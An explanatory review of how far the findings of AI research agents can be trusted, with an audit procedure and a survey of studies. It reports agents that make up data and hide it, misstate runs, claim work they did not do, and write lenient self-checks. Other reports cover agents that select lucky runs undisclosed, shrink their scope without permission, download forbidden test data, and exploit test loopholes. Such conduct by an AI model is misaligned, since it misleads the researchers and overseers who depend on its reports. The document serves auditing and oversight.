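Saved records help an auditor only if the relevant part can be found. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that organises its records for auditing. After each request to one of its agents, the system saves the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the settings, with a readable summary. It also saves a version of the code labelled with the round and the request.

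To test these records, the researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or deleting a caveat. They did this five times with different selections. An auditing agent running GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for the altered claims. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of altered claims found, was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report. A perfect score is 1. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without records was probably flagging too few claims rather than guessing.

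The same auditor did worse on two other systems, whose records were less organised. One report was altered to say that 58.7% of the stars had data in a certain colour band, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the true figure was in a separate file that the dataset summary only pointed to. All three audits of another report missed the deletion of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same validation data. The evidence was in the logs but spread over several experiments.

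Queen and colleagues also gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find 36 planted errors in a paper. The four who had the records and an auditing agent found 3.5 errors each on average, only about a tenth of the total, and the four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. The second group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so the study can't show how much of the advantage came from the records and how much from having an AI assistant.

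In both experiments the records were accurate and the researchers altered only the report, but real faults can be in the research itself. The auditing agent did catch one such fault. It found that the system had downloaded hidden test data, against its instructions, while building a model of protein mutations. The records showed when the download happened, so the team could go back to the last clean version, block the source and repeat only the later rounds.

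### An audit in order

1. Save the records while the pipeline runs. Each run needs its code version, data version, settings, random seed, start time and complete output, including runs that failed. Software that the agents can't edit should write the log. The pipeline should also keep the data and trained models that a rerun would need. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, tried to audit 188 projects by AI agents and had to exclude 79 because a dataset or trained model was missing.

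2. Link each result to a run before the audit begins. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a form on which authors fill in one row for each figure or table of results and say which code produced it. An agent can fill in the same form. It's better still to have a script copy the numbers from the result files into the paper, so that nobody types them by hand, as *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) recommends.

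3. Trace the numbers that the conclusion depends on. These are usually the headline result and the baseline it claims to beat, since an error in either changes the size of the improvement. Then trace a random sample of the others, because an agent may be careful only with the numbers it expects someone to check.

4. Compare the described method with the code. This catches errors that correct numbers can hide. Shen and colleagues found that 33 of the 96 projects they could audit reproduced their reported results, but in eight of those 33 the code did not match the paper's claims.

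5. Count the runs behind each reported best. Use the log of launched jobs, not the agent's summary, and include runs that crashed or that the agent stopped early. Count every combination of settings, seeds, datasets and measures that could have supplied the reported number. Gaps in the run numbers may mean that someone deleted results. *Beyond fabrication* describes a study by the research group Epoch AI in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the study removed selection that the task did not allow.

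6. Rerun the results that matter most, and any whose records are missing or contradictory. *ScientistOne* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which runs the submitted program again and compares its score with the one in the paper. Rerunning with the same seed tests whether the record is accurate. New seeds test whether the result was lucky, and new data test whether it carries over.

7. Record what each finding means, and keep "wrong" separate from "could not check".

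A rerun has to follow the original procedure closely. An auditor may repair a file path or install missing software, but if it changes the method, it is no longer testing the paper's claim. Shen and colleagues audited a project that reported a score of 99.42 on an anomaly detection test. Their auditing system ran the full evaluation and got the same score. Codex ran a simplified version to save compute and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the improvement.

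Another project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun gave 30.66. The auditing system found that the file for the trained model contained a web page, so the full procedure could not run. It therefore classed the result as blocked rather than as a false claim. The system's verdicts on the code and on the results both matched a manual audit for only 71% of the projects, though that was twice as often as Codex's.

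| Finding | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The number and the code both match the paper | The record supports the claim, though the experiment may be badly designed | Judge the design separately |
| The number matches but the code does something else | The result may be real, but the explanation is wrong | Correct the description or run the described method |
| The number belongs to another run or measure | Misattribution | Insert the right number and check whether the conclusion survives |
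| No source for the number | The agent may have invented it, or computed it without saving it | Ask for the calculation or rerun |
| The rerun cannot finish | Blocked, with no verdict on the claim | Restore the missing data, model or software |
| A complete rerun gives a clearly different number | The record does not support the claim | Withdraw the number until someone explains the difference |
| The reported best comes from many undisclosed runs | Post-hoc selection, so the number is probably too high | Report the number of runs and test the winner on new data |

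A paper can match its code and logs exactly and still rest on bad science. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent treated genes as members of the same family if their names began with the same letters, such as "CD". This made that round's conclusion unreliable, even though an auditor could have traced every number to the right file. Someone caught the mistake in a later audit by checking how the code defined a gene family, which takes some knowledge of biology.

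### From a reported number back to its run

Suppose an agent's paper says that a new training method reaches "a mean accuracy of 84.6% over five seeds, against 81.9% for the baseline". An auditor first searches the result files for the 84.6% and finds two matches, a timer reading of 84.6 seconds and the test accuracy of run 83, recorded as 0.8462.

The record for run 83 shows that it used the seventeenth group of settings the agent tried, with seed 3, so its score is from a single run and is not a mean. The other four runs with the same settings scored 83.1%, 83.4%, 82.8% and 83.6%, which makes the mean of all five 83.5%. The baseline's 81.9% is correctly a mean over five seeds. Comparing the two means reduces the improvement from 2.7 points to 1.6.

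Next the auditor counts the runs. The job log shows 120 for the new method, covering 24 groups of settings with five seeds each, all scored on the same test set. The paper reports only the best group. That group's five scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.3. Even if all 24 groups were equally good, we would expect the best mean to be about 0.6 points above the average by luck, so perhaps only 1 point of the 1.6-point gain is real.

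The code matches the paper's description of the method, so the auditor reruns the winning settings and the baseline with five new seeds each, on data that the search never used. The new method leads by 0.9 points. But the log shows that the agent tuned the baseline less than the new method, trying only one group of settings for it. The auditor records a misattributed number and an undisclosed selection, and asks for a baseline tuned over 24 groups of settings before anyone credits the remaining 0.9 points to the method.

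## How reliable the findings of research agents have proved

In 2026, AI agents proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years and also wrote papers that contradicted the agents' own logs. How reliable their findings look depends heavily on the kind of research and how it was checked.

### Conditions that scientists set in advance

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tested nine agents on 15 problems. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the benchmark's conditions, and 114 failed on research integrity. The agents had no time limit, and six of the problems came with eight high-end graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times so that it could review and improve its submission.

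The agents differed widely:

| Model | Papers that passed on integrity (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Conditions on files and scientific success met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
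| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

A paper failed if it broke even one condition, so the 114 failures can't be counted as 114 cases of fraud. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the integrity conditions, but only four of its 15 papers met all of them. Strict grading doesn't explain most of the result, however. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the integrity conditions, 31 of the top three agents' 45 papers passed, but still none from the other six agents.

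The most common failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 papers. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, often because the agent had attached a real number to the wrong run or measure. In 68, the agent claimed work it had not done.

Only one of the 135 papers came with all the required files and records. Many of the missing items were records such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a training log for every random seed. A finding can be correct without these, but nobody can tell whether the agent chose its analysis after seeing the results. In addition, 83 papers missed a scientific target. Under the looser grade, 12 papers met the scientist's standard of success.

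To find out why, the researchers read the records of 64 runs and identified three recurring behaviours. The most common, in 58 runs, was lenient self-checking. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but the script that launched its experiments included them at only one size. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run, using the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent continued to rely on this check in later reviews.

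In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of trying another approach. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method lost to the baseline on the full dataset and did worse on all three additional materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, it wrote a paper that disclosed the failure, and checked only that its records were complete. In 21 runs, agents reduced the scope of the project without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

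More time did not seem to help. For a given agent, longer runs were no more likely to meet the conditions than shorter ones.

One weakness of the benchmark is that GPT-6 Astra both judged the papers and ranked first. In its own 15 papers, it found no mismatches with the code and no numbers that contradicted the evidence. Its work may have been better, or it may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make. The human check on its judging can't settle this, because the scientists read papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none by Astra. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded some of the papers for a separate audit, it passed twice as many but ranked the agents' developers in the same order. Astra's lead is therefore probably real, though the number of integrity failures depends a lot on the judge.

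For the papers they did read, the scientists agreed with the judge on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal, though agreement was easy because nearly every paper fell short. They agreed less about overall quality, and a paper that met every condition could still be poor science. The rubrics covered about 75% of the scientists' comments on quality and impact, and the judge's verdict matched theirs on only 64% of those.

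Agents look better when they only have to complete one step of a project. *ARE-bench* (Huang, 2026) describes 75 tasks taken from researchers' real sessions with agents, including outdated files and failed attempts. The best of seven models met every checklist item on 66.2% of them. Three of the models passed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the requested output and general good practice, but between 28% and 40% when it also required them to respect earlier decisions and the state of the files. A grader who sees only the finished output would miss the errors that the fuller checklist caught.

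### Experts who had already studied the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional credit for graphics processors, and web access. The researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the subject unusually well, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues called this a shadow evaluation.

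The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed research directions close to those of the human authors, then ruled them out using small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. Their tests were too weak to detect much, but the agents presented the negative results as real findings. According to R&D World, the reviewer David Africa wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

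Better feedback alone would probably not have saved these papers. The researchers had told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts, and these reviews never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. They also raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and did not redesign the research. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

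Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the scores were so low that reviewer bias is unlikely to have changed the decision. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software and saw nearly all the same failures. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor the model used originally is its company's latest.

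Epoch AI tested newer models on tasks from its staff's regular jobs, such as planning research projects and graphic design. People grade the results by the standard they expect of employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported about 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

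On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any pipeline where a model chooses between its own drafts. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The standard is one employer's, and some of the tasks have little to do with research.

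### Measured gains, before and after correction

A measured result is easier to check than a paper, but someone still has to look at how the agent obtained it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover a new machine-learning technique. The agents had to improve on a strong existing method for training language models. The researchers compared the agents' work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

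Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs until one produced a good result. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Claude Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

Claude Fable 5 showed no improvement without the lucky reruns. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared runs of similar length and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to be copied from earlier methods that the agent had access to.

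Newer models that had probably memorised the SDPO paper still scored below the original, and so did Claude Fable 5 when it received the paper's text. This suggests that agents still have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as finding them, but all of this evidence comes from one technique.

Very large improvements deserve particular suspicion. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines agents that improve by revising their own instructions, some of which had reportedly gained 10 to 40 percentage points. It audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks with three models. With some exceptions, a single added sentence reproduced the gain, because it told the agent to do something the benchmark rewarded on most tasks. The gain vanished once the researchers repaired the benchmark. More typical differences between methods, around 3 points, were too small to detect in a single run.

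Other measured gains have held up well. In the research environments of *Scientist World* (2026), agents try to beat a published method and are then scored on a held-out test. On that test, 84% of the runs that started from the published method beat it, as did 74% of those that designed a new method from scratch. If the agents' changes had made no real difference, only about half of the runs would have come out ahead by luck. Only 8% of the runs that improved an existing method, and 5% of those that designed a new one, gained in training but got worse on the test. These figures count small gains as well as large ones, but they are good evidence that agents can make real improvements when someone else controls the test.

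Agents can make real improvements without new ideas. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) sorted 252 solutions by AI research agents, each the best of three attempts at a task. A Claude model labelled the solutions, people reviewed the labels, and only three solutions counted as novel. Most of the others combined established techniques. When agents departed from standard practice, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the test than to find a new approach that worked. A real improvement may also be limited to the setting where the agent found it. For example, a method from the weak-to-strong study gave no clear benefit in Anthropic's production system.

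### Twelve weeks with 936 agents

The largest experiment so far let agents check one another's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a November 2026 preprint on it, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace and produced 936 studies. Most studies tested language models small enough for other agents to rerun the code. People chose the topics and supplied the computers, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

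The agents' numbers were very reliable. A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from, and agents who recomputed headline findings from those files reproduced every one they tested. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected something they had claimed before their study came out. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, a far lower share than in the published psychology literature. Agents earned the same credit for negative results as for positive ones, which removed one of the usual pressures to drift toward high scores.

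The conclusions were much less reliable than the numbers. A guest editor turned 276 referee criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. These are rates among criticisms, so they don't show what share of the studies was wrong. Agents also tended to misread null results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported one, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Agents once plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

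Referees that ran or read the code did much better than those that saw only the text. Text-only referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the corrected papers discussed the limitation. During an outage, the agent that edited the community's journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers, and another replaced failed attempts with correct ones. The editor's warning led another agent to check its own submission, where it found leaked answers. Without the leak, that study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

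Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour comes from a preprint that compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models read the texts without knowing who had written them and rated the agents' work about two points higher out of ten for rigour. But all of the agents' overall advantage came from the first laboratory, and papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. The preprint also found that all 21 of the text-only AI judges it checked failed a simple test with scrambled text, so ratings by models that saw only the text are weak evidence of rigour.

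The evidence on novelty is stronger. Continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without erasing old ones, was the agents' most popular topic. The preprint compared 125 of their studies on it with 166 human papers. It found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. And 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. But the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, while the agents' studies had not been selected in this way, so the real gap is probably smaller.

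### Tasks that no one could finish honestly

Some agents invent data when they can't get any. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, for instance because a data file was empty. The only right response was to stop and explain the problem. In one task, a file of sensor readings had column headings but no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave vibration and temperature figures for the machines, and recommended a maintenance schedule.

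Of the 231 runs, 34.2% had an integrity problem. In more than half of these, the work was flawed but the researchers saw no misconduct. Explicit misconduct occurred in 36 runs, or 15.6% of the total. Kimi 2.5 Pro accounted for a third of those 36, while Claude had one and GPT-5.2 had two. No model used test data improperly or reported only its favourable measures, although three tasks were designed to tempt them into each. The models seemed to have learned the familiar rules of data science better than they had learned to stop when evidence is missing.

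The most useful result comes from a comparison of two sets of instructions. The standard ones forbade the agent to stop, ask for help or report failure before it had finished the report. The researchers repeated the missing-data tasks with and without this pressure:

| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Made up data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
| Made up data and hid it | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

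Removing the pressure made the agents much more honest about inventing data, but no less likely to invent it. The study also reports that every model invented data in all three of these tasks, but its own repeat runs contradict this.

These rates can't be applied to ordinary research, where most tasks have an honest solution. The models are several generations old, and the researchers labelled the runs themselves without measuring how well they agreed with one another. The test is most relevant to pipelines that reward only finished papers, because they give an agent no reward for stopping.

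### Proofs that a computer checked

Agents' most reliable findings are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. 黄 (2026) notes in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* that some came with proofs that a computer can check. The release, which theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. The result implies that for many such problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems in computer science exactly.

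OpenAI also published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. To use Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. Lean then tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if even one doesn't. Confident prose or a plausible outline has no effect on the result. A proof that passes is therefore no less trustworthy if an agent made thousands of attempts to find it.

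The proof is also evidence that agents can do more than recombine known techniques. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Lean checks only the proof of the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. In *No. 036*, a newsletter on how AI is affecting science, Torres (2026) points to such a gap in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. Someone who understands the subject has to compare the two statements, but that takes much less work than checking the whole proof. A verified proof may also explain very little. Torres describes a group of mathematicians trying to extract a readable argument from a verified proof that nobody yet understands.

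Someone still has to review work that has no formal proof. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of coding agents to make useful progress in several fields and not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers estimated that a full review would take them months and released the output unedited. The reliability of the unverified part is unknown until someone reviews it.

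### Findings confirmed in the laboratory

In biology, the corresponding check is an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that evidence for the full cycle, from a hypothesis to an experiment to a better hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. The developers of FutureHouse's Robin, one of the best-known examples, reported that it suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness, and that tests on retinal cells supported the idea. Those tests don't show that the drug would help patients.

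Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape* catalogues AI systems for science. The systems it lists as tested in the laboratory include CRISPR-GPT, which plans gene-editing experiments, and Latent-Y, which designs antibodies. Many of the other systems in the catalogue have only benchmark results.

People were closely involved in much of this work. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes both Robin and Google's Co-Scientist as systems that kept expert oversight. The confirmed findings therefore show what agents can achieve when scientists discard weak ideas and run the experiments, but they may provide little evidence about how an agent performs alone.

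A confirmed finding also doesn't show how many others failed. If a laboratory tests ten of an agent's suggestions and one works, that one may be valuable, but the agent is much less reliable than one whose suggestions usually work. Anyone judging such a system should ask for the results of every tested suggestion and the rule for choosing which to test. In one protein-design competition that Torres describes, an AI prompt determined which designs went to the laboratory. The organisers published the prompt but not how the software around it worked.

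### Why some checks can withstand a long search

An accurate check can make an unreliable agent useful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a proof and only one is correct. If a proof checker accepts the correct proof and one in a million of the wrong ones, an accepted proof has about a 99.9% chance of being correct. If a reader instead accepts the correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones, about 50 wrong proofs are accepted too, and an accepted proof has only about a 2% chance of being correct.

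Laboratory tests fall in between. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 hypotheses are true, and an experiment confirms 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It confirms 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so 64% of the confirmed hypotheses are true. If a second laboratory that doesn't share the first one's mistakes repeats the experiment on those 125, about 64 true and two false ones pass again, and the share that is true rises to about 97%.

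The failed projects lacked a check that the agent couldn't bypass. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 wrote the program that marked its own work complete. In InnovationEval, the agents chose which of their near-identical runs to report. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received critical reviews, but they could add a caveat and carry on. In contrast, Lean rejects a proof with a missing step even if the agent adds a caveat, and an agent can't change a laboratory measurement by rewriting the paper.

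Strong checks cover only part of research. Researchers can't use Lean to judge whether a theorem matters, or a cell experiment to decide which disease to study. Zitnik also points out that checking a mathematical result costs almost nothing, while each biological test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. This makes it much harder to search through large numbers of biological hypotheses and reject the bad ones by testing.

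### Comparisons with human researchers

None of these studies compares agents with people under equal conditions. *SciIntegrity-Bench* did not test people. Lee and colleagues did not ask any scientists to attempt the 15 problems, so nobody knows how many human papers would pass their integrity check. Many would probably fail, because human researchers rarely keep a dated plan and complete logs for every run.

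In the shadow evaluation, the human authors had spent months on their questions, while the agents had six days. InnovationEval compared the agents with a technique that was published because it worked, and left out the ideas people had tried and abandoned. A fairer test would give several researchers the same 3,000 hours of computing and count how many found nothing. Anthropic's August 2026 study did include 28 researchers, but only the agents could see scores and revise their ideas.

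An agent that solves a famous open problem has succeeded where people had not, but its success rate is unknown because nobody has reported how many other problems it attempted.

To compare people and agents directly, researchers would give both the same unpublished question and computing budget, and similar access to earlier work. Experts would grade the results without knowing who had produced them, and the researchers would report every attempt.

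### The studies side by side

| Study | Task | Checker | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 15 open problems set by scientists | AI judge with rubrics that scientists had edited | None of 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity | The judge was also a contestant, and no people attempted the problems |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Questions from two unpublished papers | Authors of those papers | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 | Two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them |
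| Owen and Bye | Discovering a better training technique | Researchers who examined and corrected the measurements | At most 15% of the human method's gain | One technique, chosen because it had worked |
| Hong | Epoch AI's regular work | People applying the standard for employees | None of six models met the standard on any task | One employer, and not all the tasks are research |
| Maier, on the 936 studies | Studies mainly of small language models | Other agents, reruns of code and AI judges | Numbers reproduced, but many conclusions did not survive criticism | Human comparisons used AI ratings or only accepted papers |
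| Yang and colleagues | 33 tasks with no honest way to finish | The researchers, using checklists | Explicit misconduct in 15.6% of runs | Artificial tasks and older models |
| *Scientist World* | Beating published methods | Held-out test | 84% of runs beat the method they set out to improve | Counts small gains as successes |
| OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | Famous open problem | Lean | Proved | Unknown success rate across all the problems attempted |
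| Laboratory findings reviewed by Zitnik | Biological hypotheses | Laboratory experiments | Several confirmed | Experts were often involved, and failures are hard to count |

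## What people should check and how often

When researchers can't settle a question with Lean or a laboratory experiment, someone has to read the work and decide whether to believe it, and agents write papers much faster than people can read them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

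### Why careful review can still fail

Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that honest, careful reviewers could approve a dangerous AI system even if no agent was trying to deceive them. The paper considers a developer that uses AI agents to research whether its next model is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't safely give the model a chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much weight to give the results.

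Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' mistakes would be harder to spot:

- Developers train agents to win people's approval, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones that reviewers tend to miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.
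- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so their papers are less independent than papers by different people.
- Agents produce so much research that the connections between results become hard to trace, and reviewers have to hurry.
- The solution to a hard problem may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Volume and similarity are already problems. Similarity showed up in Anthropic's August 2026 study, where almost all the methods that agents tried against sycophancy followed the same earlier paper. The concern about mistakes that win approval is an inference from how selection works. When reviewers' approval decides which work is kept, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers approved.

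It is less clear how much agents' mistakes differ from people's. Most faults that auditors have found in agents' papers, such as reporting the luckiest run, are familiar from human research. Wen and colleagues say people can still understand their agents' ideas, though they call a few of the ideas alien. They expect agents to produce hard-to-verify ideas if developers reward only results, and they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand.

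Reviewers miss many mistakes in papers written by people, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether they miss more in papers written by agents. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published machine-learning papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes in each, most often in the mathematics. A fair test would have the same reviewers check human and agent papers on the same questions, with an independent way to establish which findings were right.

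The stakes also depend on whether someone can correct a mistake later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", a mistake that later experiments and theory corrected. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between feedback and safety, because trying the real thing gives the most direct feedback but may be unsafe. If a pipeline only makes a program faster, a mistaken approval usually wastes some computing time, so much lighter review is enough.

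### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper is correct, people can combine the evidence incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, then reads ten independent studies. Each study would have an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming, so each reassuring result halves the odds of scheming. Ten reassuring results would reduce the odds to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

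Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the studies come out reassuring 80% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The odds of scheming after ten reassuring results are then

$$0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.101,$$

which is a probability of about 9%, more than 90 times the earlier figure. Another hundred papers of the same kind would not bring it below 9%. But one equally strong study that did not rely on the theory would halve the odds, bringing the probability below 5%. It's therefore worth asking what would have to be wrong for all the results to fail together, and then paying for a study that avoids that assumption.

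Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges, because AI judges tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The study treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may just reflect ambiguous sentences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family or the prompt did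 not remove the shared errors.

### Starting with problems that have a measurement

Anthropic's researchers reply that much useful alignment research doesn't depend on such judgements. Chen and colleagues answer the argument by Bowkis and colleagues by saying that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works in their own study. They accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

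Progress on measurable problems might still help with problems that can't be measured. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people use AI on problems whose results nobody can grade. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can evaluate experimental alignment research about as well as they evaluate ordinary science, and that automating it would help a great deal with automating the more conceptual kind.

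This reply is convincing for the ten failures in Anthropic's study, where the improvements mostly held up in a different kind of test. But people still have to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a failure nobody has noticed has no benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to start designing the metrics, and a flaw in a metric would affect all the research aimed at improving scores on it.

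People's time is probably better spent on the tests than on suggesting methods. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

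### How well people find errors

People are not very good at finding errors in research, whoever wrote it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that human reviewers find only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters plant in papers. In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, even researchers who had an hour and an auditing agent to help them found only about a tenth of the planted errors. The agent did reduce wasted effort. According to Queen and colleagues, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error was nine times as high with the agent as without it.

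Neither result measures the effect of time pressure, which would require giving some reviewers more time than others. Hurrying probably makes reviews worse, as does trusting the agent. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes "automation complacency", a well-documented tendency to confirm an automated system's decisions instead of questioning them. Reviewers also get little practice at finding errors when the agent is usually right.

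AI tools can do part of the search. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Combining systems worked much better here than in Kohli's experiment because only one system has to notice an error, while a vote needs a majority. The study did not count false alarms, which also add up when several systems check the same paper.

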